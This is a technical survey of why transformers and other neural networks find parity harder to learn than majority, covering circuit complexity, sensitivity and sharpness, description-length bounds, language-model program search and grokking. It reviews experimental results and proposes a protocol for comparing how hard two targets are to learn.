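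TC⁰ adds gates that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. Parity is easy for TC⁰ because these gates can implement the counting networks of Rumelhart and colleagues. A standard example of a hard problem is directed reachability, which asks whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. It is hard for TC⁰ only if a standard but unproved conjecture is true.

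The star-free languages are the sets of strings that first-order logic can define using only the symbols and their order. By this measure, "two ones are adjacent" is easy, because it means that some position and the next both hold a 1. Parity and "the length is even" are hard, because both require counting modulo 2, although AC⁰ circuits handle even length trivially, since each length has its own circuit.

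C-RASP is a small programming language designed to match what transformers can do. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and it can add, subtract and compare such counts. Majority is easy to compute this way, since a program only has to compare the number of ones with the number of zeros. On 00110111, these counts are 5 and 3, so the program answers 1. Parity is hard because no fixed C-RASP program computes it at every length.

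Functions computed by AC⁰ circuits have low average sensitivity, but low average sensitivity does not guarantee that a function has an AC⁰ circuit. *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011) cites a theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan that an AC⁰ circuit with d layers has an average sensitivity of at most a constant times (log n)ᵈ. Parity and majority both exceed this bound for long strings, so neither is in AC⁰. Primality has bounded average sensitivity but is also outside AC⁰, by the theorem of Allender, Saks and Shparlinski. High sensitivity does not rule out a TC⁰ circuit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that sensitivity grows in proportion to n for multiplication and for finding a median, which are both in TC⁰.

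### Transformers built by hand to compute parity

A transformer can compute parity if someone chooses its weights. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built one with two layers, which reads the string together with an extra marker at position 0. The first layer pays equal attention to all positions, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones and n counts the marker as well. Each position i also receives i/n from its positional encoding, the numbers that tell a transformer where a symbol stands. The network can then compute, up to a factor of 1/n,

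max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)

which is 1 at position k and 0 at every other position. The second layer compares odd with even positions to find out which group contains the 1. For 00110111, k is 5, and since position 5 is odd, the network answers "odd".

The network classified every string correctly in a test with lengths from 1 to 1,000, but only by a tiny margin. For even n, its final score is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where the designer chooses the constant c. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000004. Layer normalisation, which rescales a list of values to a fixed spread, can make the margin as large as desired if the implementation omits the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak still failed to train transformers on parity.

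Later designs removed some of this one's unusual features, such as an encoding that depends on the string's length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) does so with three layers. The design in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) needs four layers, but it uses ordinary attention without layer normalisation, and it still works if each position can attend only to earlier ones.

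They also proved that a single layer cannot compute parity at every length. In one layer, each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) outputs a ratio of linear functions of the bits, so the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree determine the answer. A theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of such a function to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, but parity has average sensitivity n. Majority is within this limit, and one head can compute it.

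*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that, for strings of fixed length m, a single attention-only layer needs exactly m heads to compute parity, however wide or precise the layer is. With k heads, multiplying out the denominators turns the layer's decision into the sign of a polynomial whose terms are products of k factors, each depending on at most one bit. If there are k + 1 bits, every term ignores at least one of them and is therefore uncorrelated with parity, so the whole polynomial is too. A polynomial whose sign always matched parity would be correlated with it, so k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits.

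Two heads are enough for two bits. If c is the number of ones, the heads can contribute

(c + 4.75)/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2)

which is 0.375 for c = 0, −0.042 for c = 1 and 0.063 for c = 2. The sign alternates as parity requires.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer a reason why training tends to miss such weights. Attention averages over the string, so one flipped bit usually changes the average by only about 1/n. To change the label, the network must amplify this small difference through large weights or layer normalisation, and a slight change in the weights disrupts the amplification.

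They measure this fragility as sharpness. With labels of +1 and −1, sharpness is the mean squared change in the output when all the weights move a short distance in a random direction. They prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes f exactly, its sharpness on very long strings is at least about

(average sensitivity of f) / n

however short the move. For parity this is 1, the same error as a network that always outputs 0. For majority it is about 0.8/√n, which approaches 0, so the theorem predicts no difficulty.

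Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each target and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, and hardly rose with length. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

The averages for 25 bits come from 39 successful runs, so gradient descent can find full parity in a transformer at that length. The theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns the limit of very long strings and gives no length at which training must fail. It also describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes to reach it.

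Sharp minima may also affect how a transformer labels unseen strings. Hahn and Rofin gave random labels to all 1,024 ten-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. A random target has an average sensitivity of about 5, because flipping a bit changes the label half of the time. The trained transformers' labels for the full set had a lower average sensitivity, and networks trained on these labels had lower sharpness than networks trained on the original random labels.

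Kövér and colleagues replace the average with the full distribution of sensitivities over strings. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly has many strings where no single bit flip changes the answer. In their framework, targets without such strings are unlearnable at large lengths. Parity is one such target, and so is reading the first bit, since every string then has a sensitivity of exactly 1. Majority is not ruled out, because it has many strings with zero sensitivity. This criterion therefore ranks majority as easier than reading one bit, while average sensitivity ranks it as harder. Chiang and Cholak provide some evidence for the new ranking. They found that transformers trained to report the first bit could fail on longer strings, and that multiplying the attention scores by log n helped.

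### Seven theories and three experiments

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with what transformers learn. Five are average sensitivity and the four classes described above, and the other two concern communication. In massively parallel computation (MPC), the input is divided among machines with small memories, and a target is easy if they can compute it in a fixed number of rounds of messages. In the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), the string is cut in two, and a target is easy if a fixed-size summary of the first part, plus a fixed number of its symbols, is enough to finish the task. A one-bit summary is enough for parity, but majority needs a count that grows with the string.

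In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch, each on strings of a single length between 8 and 256 bits. They used training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds for each size and 2,048 training steps per run. In the second, they trained on 8,192 examples of 8 to 32 bits and tested on lengths up to 256, using three model sizes and nine positional encodings. In the third, they gave five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of the task, three solved examples and a string of up to 128 bits. The models had to answer directly, with reasoning turned off.

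To put different base rates on one scale, the study uses normalised accuracy,

(a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the accuracy and b is the score of the best constant answer. A target counts as easy if at least one run, or one language model, reaches 90% at the greatest length. The length test also requires the same trained network to reach 90% at every shorter length. For parity, 90% corresponds to a raw accuracy of 95%. In the table, "All/Any" stands for the targets "all bits are ones" and "at least one bit is a one".

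| Theory or experiment | All/Any | Majority | Parity | Sparse parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star-free | easy | hard | hard | easy |
| AC⁰ | easy | hard | hard | easy |
| TC⁰ | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| C-RASP | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| MPC | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| BAPO | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Average sensitivity | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| Result: trained from scratch, same length | easy | easy | hard | easy |
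| Result: trained from scratch, longer strings | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| Result: pretrained, no reasoning | easy | hard | hard | not tested |

On these four targets, C-RASP and average sensitivity match the results of both experiments with small transformers, but the parity result does not support the explanation behind C-RASP. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, training accuracy was only 49.7% to 59.1% across the five seeds, below the 63.7% that a single threshold unit achieves. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so the networks failed to memorise 256 labels. A limit on rules that work at every length cannot explain that failure, and Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is optimisation.

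They consider average sensitivity closest to the right mechanism. But Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about very long strings, and their own transformers learned parity on strings three times as long as the eight-bit ones. Singhal and colleagues' transformer also fitted 100,000 parity labels perfectly, though it did not generalise. The failure at eight bits may therefore be largely due to the training settings, including the limit of 2,048 steps.

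The table below shows how well each theory's predictions matched the experiments across the whole suite, which also includes retrieval, addition, brackets and graphs. The last row is a baseline that classifies every task as hard.

| Theory | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer strings (16 tasks) | Pretrained (17 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
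| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Average sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" for every task | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Average sensitivity has smaller totals because it applies only to some of the tasks. C-RASP does best among the others and clearly beats the baseline on transformers trained from scratch. TC⁰ and MPC, which classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, do worse than the baseline. On pretrained models without reasoning, none of the theories that cover all 17 tasks comes close to the baseline. Altabaa and colleagues observe that predictions that a task is hard were more accurate than predictions that it is easy, which is partly to be expected when most tasks turn out to be hard.

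With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved every task except brackets, addition and one retrieval task on the same prompts at every length up to 128. Parity and majority both went from hard to easy. Hahn and Rofin's account predicts this for parity, because when a model writes down every running parity, the sensitivity of each step stays constant as the string gets longer. When they trained transformers with such intermediate steps, sharpness remained low even on strings of about 300 bits.

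### What can reverse a ranking

Whether majority or sparse parity is easier to learn can depend on the number of examples. For strings of 100 bits, if sparse parity depends on three of them, there are 161,700 possible sets of relevant bits. A learner could try every set for sparse parity, and for majority it could weight each bit by its correlation with the label. With ten examples, about 158 wrong sets still fit the sparse-parity labels, so the search is close to guessing, while the correlation method reaches about 58% accuracy on majority. With 30 examples, the search almost certainly finds the right set and reaches 100% accuracy, while the correlation method reaches only about 63%.

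The number of relevant bits matters just as much. For 16-bit strings, parity has a lower average sensitivity than majority when three bits are relevant and a higher one when four are. The statistical-query bound also rises steeply over this range. The claim that parity is harder than majority is therefore incomplete without the number of relevant bits and the string length.

Low sensitivity does not guarantee reliable training. At 256 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of 12.8, compared with 2 or 3 for the sparse parities that Altabaa and colleagues tested. Yet at most one of their 25 runs on sparse parity succeeded at each length of 64 bits or more. Both targets still count as easy because only one run has to succeed.

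Whether a transformer can learn a target can depend on its positional encoding. A transformer that has no positional encoding, lets every position attend to the whole string and gives its answer at an added marker treats all rearrangements of a string alike. It can still compute majority, but it cannot pick out three fixed positions. In the length tests, transformers succeeded on sparse parity only with certain encodings, and no single encoding worked for every task.

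Model size and architecture also affect the order of difficulty. In a single layer of pure attention, majority needs one head at any length, while the parity of ten bits needs ten heads. In FLaRe, the best transformer scored higher on majority than on parity, while the best simple recurrent network scored higher on parity. Pretraining can reverse a ranking too. Small transformers learned majority but could not tell whether a named link appeared in a list of links, while the language models without reasoning could do the list task but failed on majority.

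Training labels can also change the result. Small transformers learned that task at nearly every size when Altabaa and colleagues labelled each link in the list as a match or not and moved the question in front of the list.

### A fair protocol for comparing two targets

These steps use majority and full parity as an example but apply to any two targets. The precautions for a single target still hold, such as removing duplicates across the split and keeping longer strings out of model selection.

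1. Use the same strings for both targets and change only the labels. At an odd length such as 31, random strings have no ties, so both targets have a base rate of exactly 50%. To compare primality with parity, sample equally from four groups: primes and composites, each with an odd or an even number of ones.
2. Score simple rules on both targets. At 31 bits, reading one bit gives 57.2% on majority, and a cut-off on the number of ones happens to give 57.2% on parity.
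3. Try the same number of configurations on each target, covering several step sizes, model sizes and positional encodings. Choose the best one for each target separately on a validation set, because a shared configuration may suit only one of them.
4. Vary the number of distinct examples and the number of training steps independently. If every run has the same number of steps, a failure may only mean that the budget was too small.
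5. Report the share of runs that succeed as well as the best run. If each run has a 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 will succeed 64% of the time.
6. Give training accuracy next to test accuracy, so that readers can tell a failure to fit the examples from a failure to generalise.
7. Repeat the comparison on a second architecture before attributing the difference to the targets themselves.

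The result is a pair of curves showing accuracy against the number of examples. If majority has higher accuracy at every sample size, it is the easier target for that architecture and length. If the curves cross, the finding to report is the sample size where they cross.

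## Description length and the search for short programs

The Python expression `lambda x:sum(x)%2` computes the parity of a list of bits in 17 characters, and `lambda x:sum(x)>50` computes the majority of 100 bits in 18. Description length is the number of symbols needed to write a rule in a fixed language. By this measure, parity is no more complex than majority, even though it is far harder for networks to learn. A learner that always returned the shortest program consistent with its examples would need few examples for either target, but finding that program would be difficult.

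### Why a short rule needs few examples

Suppose that a program of L symbols computes the target, with each symbol taken from an alphabet of A. At most Aᴸ programs have this length. If one of them is wrong on more than a share ε of new inputs, each random training example exposes it with a probability of more than ε. It therefore fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such program fits is at most Aᴸ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ gives

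ε = (L ln A + ln(1/δ)) / m

The learner does not know L, so it tries programs in order of length and stops at the first one that fits. Dividing δ among the possible lengths, with a share proportional to 1/ℓ² for length ℓ, covers all of them at the cost of a small logarithmic term. In the form that Singhal and colleagues prove, the error of the returned program is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at most

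(L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

The number of examples needed for a given error therefore grows roughly in proportion to L. With an alphabet of 128 characters and δ = 0.01, the numerator for the parity program is about 93. A thousand examples guarantee an error of at most 9.3%, and 10,000 guarantee 0.93%, however long the bit strings are. The guarantee assumes correct labels. It covers only new inputs from the same source as the training inputs, so it does not apply to strings longer than those in training.

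The bound is pessimistic for parity, because it allows for wrong programs that make only a few mistakes. A program that agrees with the target on half of all strings matches all 150 labels with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, and there are at most 2¹¹⁹ programs of 17 characters.

### The cost of the search and the choice of language

Enumeration needs very few examples but an infeasible amount of computation. Trying 2¹¹⁹ strings at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years. Most would not compile, and some would run forever, so the search also needs a time limit for each candidate. Drawing programs at random would take about as long.

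A more specialised language can make the search feasible. If every program is a list of ten positions out of 100 and computes the parity of the bits at those positions, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. A large computer can check them all, but the language cannot express majority.

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of general-purpose language matters. The shortest descriptions of a rule in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant that is the same for every rule, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. But an interpreter can take thousands of symbols, and the rules in these experiments take a few dozen, so the theorem does not determine which of two short rules is simpler.

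Singhal and colleagues' published bounds show, on a small scale, how the choice of encoding affects the guarantee. They imply a reference program for ten-bit parity of about 103 characters, or 49 tokens if each name, number and operator counts as one symbol from a set of 64. At seven bits per character and six per token, the same program takes 721 bits or 294 bits. With 1,000 examples, the error is guaranteed to be at most 53% by the first count and 23.5% by the second. A language with a built-in primality test would shorten the program for primality even more, to little more than the test's name.

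### Short programs as neural networks

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves a version of the bound for neural networks. The paper defines a small programming language whose variables are non-negative integers. Programs can add and compare variables, multiply them by constants, choose between two values and run loops. Any such program can be turned into a network whose units replace negative sums with zero.

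In this network each variable has its own unit, and a statement outside a loop takes one or two layers. To test whether two variables are equal, for example, the network takes their difference d and computes

r(d + 1) + r(d − 1) − 2r(d)

where r(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, the result is 1 when d = 0 and 0 for any other difference. With d = 3 it is 4 + 2 − 6 = 0.

A loop becomes a series of identical copies of the layers for its body. The number of copies is one more than the largest value any variable can reach. Once the loop has run the required number of times, a switch makes the remaining copies leave the variables unchanged. The network can be enormous, but its description stays short because it includes the repeated block only once, along with the number of repetitions. For a program with L statements, V variables and values up to B, the description length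 is at most of order L³V² ln B.

The example program for primality multiplies all pairs of integers from 2 to x and checks whether any product equals x. (The version printed in the main text returns 1 for composites, but reversing the last comparison would fix this.) The language can multiply only by constants, so each multiplication needs its own loop. The full program has 11 statements and 9 variables, with values up to N² for inputs up to N. For N = 1,000, its three nested loops produce about 10¹⁸ copies of the innermost layers.

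Suppose that a learner sees n random integers up to N with correct labels and returns the network with the shortest description that fits them. This network cannot have a longer description than the translated program. The number of networks with descriptions up to a given length is at most exponential in that length, so the counting argument for programs applies again. On a new integer, the probability of an error is at most

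C · L³V² · ln B / n

for some constant C, which for primality is of order (ln N)/n.

This guarantee is useful only if its error bound, (ln N)/n, is much smaller than the error rate of a learner that always answers "not prime". That rate is the share of primes, about 1/ln N, so n must be much larger than (ln N)². The requirement is weaker when yes answers are more common. The share of numbers that are sums of two squares falls only as 1/√(ln N), so n must be much larger than (ln N)^1.5. When the question is whether three numbers can be the sides of a triangle, about half of the answers are yes, and n only has to be much larger than ln N.

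The constants matter a lot for numbers of ordinary size. With L = 11 and V = 9, L³V² is 107,811. If C were 1, the guaranteed error for integers up to a million would drop below 100% only after about three million examples, three times as many as there are integers. For 100-digit numbers, about 11 billion examples, a tiny fraction of the domain, would be enough for the guarantee to match the error of the "never prime" rule. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect a finer analysis to reduce the dependence on L and V, because each layer changes only a few variables.

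Wrong labels weaken the guarantee because the shortest network that fits them has to store them as exceptions. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rises to about ρ times a factor of order ln N. For this bound to beat the rule "never prime", ρ would have to be well below 1/(ln N)², which is about 0.5% for integers up to a million.

The theorem describes a learner that returns the network with the shortest description, not one trained by gradient descent. Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find that network except brute force. Applying the result to ordinary training would require a separate proof that gradient descent tends to reach networks with short descriptions.

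### The simplicity bias of ordinary networks

Some experiments suggest that networks favour simple functions by default. A function of seven bits assigns a binary label to each of 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a small network whose weights were repeatedly drawn at random. Every function that appeared frequently had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Here, that complexity is the number of pieces needed to build the string of 128 labels, where each piece copies an earlier stretch and adds one new symbol.

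Such a correlation does not prove that the bias makes networks generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and an S-shaped function in each unit, because larger random starting weights weaken the bias towards simple functions in these networks. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training label was right, then tested them on the other 64.

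Strongly biased networks made far fewer test errors than weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels scored 50% regardless of the target. The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones most often learned a more complex one.

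Even with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If it falls more slowly, most random networks compute complex functions because there are so many more of them. In a related test, a learner chose at random among functions that fit 100 training inputs and had a complexity below some limit. Its error grew in proportion to the limit, as the program-length bound predicts.

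Full parity benefits less from this bias than its complexity suggests. Its labels for the inputs in numerical order begin 0110100110010110. Starting with 0 and appending the opposite of everything written so far, seven times, gives 128 labels. This string takes 13 Lempel–Ziv pieces, compared with about 20 for a typical random string of the same length. Yet random networks hardly ever compute parity. In Bullinaria's four-bit experiment, 11.8 billion random draws of the weights never produced it, whereas the same number of uniform draws from the 65,536 four-bit functions would produce it about 180,000 times.

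These results are compatible because the relation that Mingard and colleagues rely on is an upper limit on probability, so complex functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too. The functions that networks favour are both simple and easy to express with weighted sums.

### Description length as a training objective

An experimenter can also build description length into the objective by minimising the length of the network's description plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions on the training data. A lookup table for a balanced target takes about one bit per label, while the parity program takes 119 bits however many labels there are, so the program is shorter only when there are more than about 119 labels.

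*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* applied this objective to formal languages. Because description length changes in jumps, gradients cannot guide the search, so the paper used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. Lan and colleagues found that, for strings of n a's followed by n b's, the usual objective itself steered training away from the exact rule. The LSTM they built by hand to count correctly was not a minimum of the ordinary loss, even with penalties on large weights, but it was a minimum when the loss measured total description length.

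### Program search with a language model

Singhal and colleagues kept the idea of testing programs on labelled examples but replaced enumeration with proposals from a language model. Their method splits 200 labelled examples in half. It gives the model one half, asks for a concise Python function that explains those examples, and allows up to five attempts. A separate program runs each proposed function on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The model gets no feedback from this comparison, and its weights do not change.

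Held-out examples replace program length as the basis for bounding the error. If a program has an error rate above 4.6%, the chance that it labels 100 new examples correctly is less than 1%. With five candidates, the chance that at least one program this bad gets a perfect validation score is below 5%, whether the programs have 20 characters or 2,000. The method needs one of the five proposals to be a good program, whereas the earlier search could look among 2¹¹⁹ strings, so its success depends on how often the language model proposes a good one.

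The thirteen targets include five that need a short explanation:

- Balanced brackets, with two kinds of bracket and two bits for each symbol.
- Shifted primality, which asks whether x + 47 is prime.
- Automaton parity, which replaces every bit by the XOR of its left neighbour with "this bit or its right neighbour is 1", then takes the parity of the new string.
- Graph components, which asks whether a graph, written as a list of links, falls into more than a certain number of separate parts.
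- Hash parity, the parity of the 256 bits that the cryptographic function SHA-256 produces from the input.

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for inputs of length 100. The column for trained networks shows the best result from six models with one to two billion weights, three trained from scratch and three pretrained and then fine-tuned. The other columns show program search with two language models. "Tools" means the model could write and run code before answering.

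| Target | Best trained network | GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | GPT-5-Thinking, tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full parity | 52.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first half | 51.3 | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 random positions | 54.3 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 random positions | 51.3 | 50.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Contains the first motif | 61.5 | 78.4 | 100 | 100 |
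| Contains the second motif | 59.4 | 64.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 51.6 | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets | 52.7 | 79.9 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Automaton parity | 50.8 | 50.2 | 100 | 52.9 |
| Primality | 58.9 | 52.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted primality | 60.3 | 64.0 | 80.6 | 68.1 |
| Graph components | 65.7 | 51.0 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| Hash parity | 51.2 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-Thinking, searching for programs with tools, reached 100% on ten of the thirteen targets. The trained networks stayed near chance on every kind of parity. Poor settings probably don't explain this, at least for sparse parity. Singhal and colleagues tried step sizes from 8 down to 0.0000008 and batches of 10 to 200 examples, and no combination raised accuracy on ten-bit parity above 51.1%. They also chose the fine-tuning settings by test accuracy, which favours the networks.

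More data did not help either. The smaller transformer fitted 100,000 labels of ten-bit parity but was still at chance on new 100-bit strings. By the program-length bound, any program of about 103 characters that fits that many labels is wrong on at most 0.5% of new strings. The labels were therefore more than enough to determine the rule, but the transformer memorised them instead of learning it.

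On automaton parity, the same transformer scored 99.9% on new strings of 20 bits and 50.3% on strings of 25 bits. A lookup table would score far lower on the new 20-bit strings, so the network had learned something general at that length. On ten-bit parity, also with 20-bit strings, it did no better than a lookup table. Both targets have an average sensitivity of exactly 10 at 20 bits, so average sensitivity cannot explain the difference.

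Programs also worked on longer inputs. When Singhal and colleagues gave every method 200 ten-bit examples and tested it on inputs of up to 100 bits, the networks' accuracy fell towards 50%. The programs for three-bit parity and motif detection stayed accurate, because a line of code that looks up three positions works on a string of any length.

Results depended on whether the model wrote a program or labelled strings directly, as well as on which model was used. When GPT-5-Thinking with tools labelled each test string in a separate call, it scored 99% on full parity, 88% on first-half parity and 79% on ten-bit parity, and took about 54 seconds per string. A finished program took a fifth of a second. Two automated research agents that used GPT-5-Thinking to build conventional machine-learning models mostly scored near chance. One scored close to 33% on five balanced targets, which is below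 chance and may mean that some of its runs produced no answers.

The palindrome scores should be read with some caution. Each negative is a palindrome with one bit flipped, so at even lengths the parity of the whole string separates the two classes perfectly. Comparing one pair of mirrored bits should score only 51%, yet XGBoost reached 83.6% from 200 examples, so the data may have contained another clue, such as the flipped bit often being in the same place.

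The one imperfect palindrome score, 96.0% on 25-bit strings, could come from mislabelled strings. A palindrome of odd length is still a palindrome after its middle bit is flipped. If the generator made negatives by flipping one of the first 13 bits at random, one negative in 13 would be mislabelled, and a perfect palindrome test would score 96.2%.

### Recognising a rule or inferring it

Singhal and colleagues describe the method as recovering rules from examples. A language model might instead recognise a familiar function and write code that it has seen many times. Parity, palindromes, balanced brackets and primality are standard textbook exercises. The trained networks had no comparable prior exposure to these functions, so the 50% and 100% results do not compare two ways of learning from the same information.

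The programs for full parity and first-half parity are almost the same length. Restricting the sum to the first 50 bits adds five characters, `[:50]`. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 100% on full parity and 51.1% on the first half. Two open models with about 33 billion weights, DeepSeek-Coder and OLMo 3, also scored 100% and about 51%. Five extra characters can hardly explain the drop in accuracy. A more plausible explanation is that full parity is one of the first guesses for any unexplained string of bits, while the models had no practical way to find the variant without running code.

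GPT-5-Thinking's result on primality without tools, 52.9%, has a similar explanation. The model can write a primality test, but to confirm that primality is the rule, it has to check whether some of the 100-digit training numbers are prime, which is hardly possible without a computer. With tools, it could run the test. In one published trace, it tried odd and even numbers, digit sums, remainders, and then the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast method, which matched every label. The model used the labels to confirm a function it already knew rather than to build a new one.

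Other targets required information from the labels. In sparse parity, the model supplied the function family and the algorithm, but it needed the labels to find the ten positions, which were random. Identifying one set among 1.7 × 10¹³ takes about 44 bits. Three positions take about 17 bits, and an eight-bit motif takes 8. The published trace for ten-bit parity shows the model setting up a system of equations modulo 2, the method that gradient training cannot imitate. One hundred random strings determine all 100 unknowns with a probability of only 29%, but they usually leave just a few solutions. The true solution has ten relevant bits and the others typically have about 50, so preferring the shortest description identifies it.

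Automaton parity is stronger evidence of inference. Its definition looks complicated but reduces to a short rule: count the places where a 0 is followed by a 1, add the last bit, and check whether the total is odd. For 00110111 the count is 2 and the last bit is 1, which makes 3, so the label is 1. According to the published trace, the model tried simple parities and then a linear rule. When both failed, it searched unfamiliar combinations of features, such as the end bits and the counts of 01 and 10, and found an exact XOR rule. Nothing in the prompt named the automaton. Success depended on the model and the number of labels. GPT-5-Thinking succeeded with 200 labels and failed with 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 52.9% with 200.

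Shifted primality was meant to separate recognition from inference, since the answer depends on whether x + 47 is prime, not on whether x is. Singhal and colleagues interpret the score of 80.6% as a sign that the method often discovers the underlying structure. But a program with the exact rule would score 100%, and shortcuts based on small divisors still work after the shift. No positive example leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, or of 2 on division by 7, because x + 47 would then be divisible by 3 or 7. A model can learn to reject such numbers from the training labels without inferring the shift of 47.

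If the shifted negatives end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as XGBoost's 59.3% suggests, then a program that rejects numbers with the forbidden remainders for 3, 7, 11 and 13 scores about 76%. Extending the test to all primes up to 29 raises the score to just over 80%. Five rewordings of the prompt produced scores from 77.9% to 86.7%, which this shortcut could also explain. The published scores are not enough to tell whether the programs used it, but reading their code would settle the question.

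Hash parity stayed at chance for every method. Singhal and colleagues included it as a stress test because SHA-256 outputs behave like random bits. One direct-labelling result reached 54%, but it came from 100 test strings, where guessing has a standard deviation of five points. The target still has a short description, because Python's standard library includes SHA-256. A program for it takes fewer than 100 characters, which is shorter than the reference program for ten-bit parity, and a model with tools could confirm the right guess in one run. The failure therefore reflects how unlikely the models were to propose that function, and it shows that they do not simply prefer shorter programs.

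The prompts also indicated to the language model that a short exact rule probably existed, information unavailable to any trained network. All five rewordings asked for a short function built from logical or mathematical operations, and four also ruled out a trainable model. Five ordinary data sets, on subjects such as income and mushrooms, had no such rule, and on these program search did about as well as standard methods. In those experiments Singhal and colleagues randomly rescaled and shifted every feature so that the model would not recognise the data. They took no similar precaution with the named rules, apart from the shift by 47.

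Both language models are now well behind the current ones, so their failures on shifted primality and automaton parity are weak evidence of what present systems can do. If a newer model scored higher, it would still be unclear whether it had inferred the functions or recognised them. To find out, an experimenter could generate random short programs, discard any that match a named function, and pair each of the rest with a named function of the same length and base rate. If the model did equally well on both groups, familiarity would not explain its success. If it did well only on the named functions, it would mostly have used the 200 labels to identify a function it already knew.

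## What training curves show about memorising and generalising

Each training step changes a network, so researchers plot its accuracy on the training and test sets against the number of steps. They then try to work out from the two curves how it learned.

The best-known example is the long delay that Power and colleagues found on modular division and named grokking. The word came to imply an explanation, that a network memorises first and finds the rule later. This explanation fits modular arithmetic fairly well. On sparse parity, studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether there is a delay at all.

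### The usual explanation of grokking

Early in training, the loss gradient is much stronger than weight decay, so the network moves to weights that fit the training labels. Many of these weights are large because they fit particular examples. Once the network fits the labels, the loss gradient is almost zero. Many other weight settings would fit just as well, and weight decay now has the most influence on which one the network approaches. A general rule can give equally confident answers with smaller weights than a stored table, so weight decay slowly moves the network towards the rule. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* credits a theoretical analysis of this fast fitting and slow decay to Boursier and colleagues (2025).

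A toy calculation shows why the change can look sudden. Suppose a network's output for a new string is the sum of a correct component of size 1 and an error left over from the stored examples. The error varies randomly from string to string, with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. Each training step shrinks σ by 0.1%, so σ halves every 693 steps.

| Steps after the training labels fit | σ | Test accuracy |
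| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 128 | 50.3% |
| 1,386 | 32 | 51.2% |
| 2,772 | 8 | 55.0% |
| 4,158 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 5,544 | 0.5 | 97.7% |

The error shrinks at the same rate throughout the period, but accuracy rises by five points in the first half and 43 in the second.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the explanation into a formula for the length of the delay. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The squared norm V, which is the sum of all the squared weights, then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ. If nothing else changes the weights, the time from fitting the training set to generalising is

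ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

where V_mem is the squared norm when the training labels first fit and V_post is its value once the network generalises.

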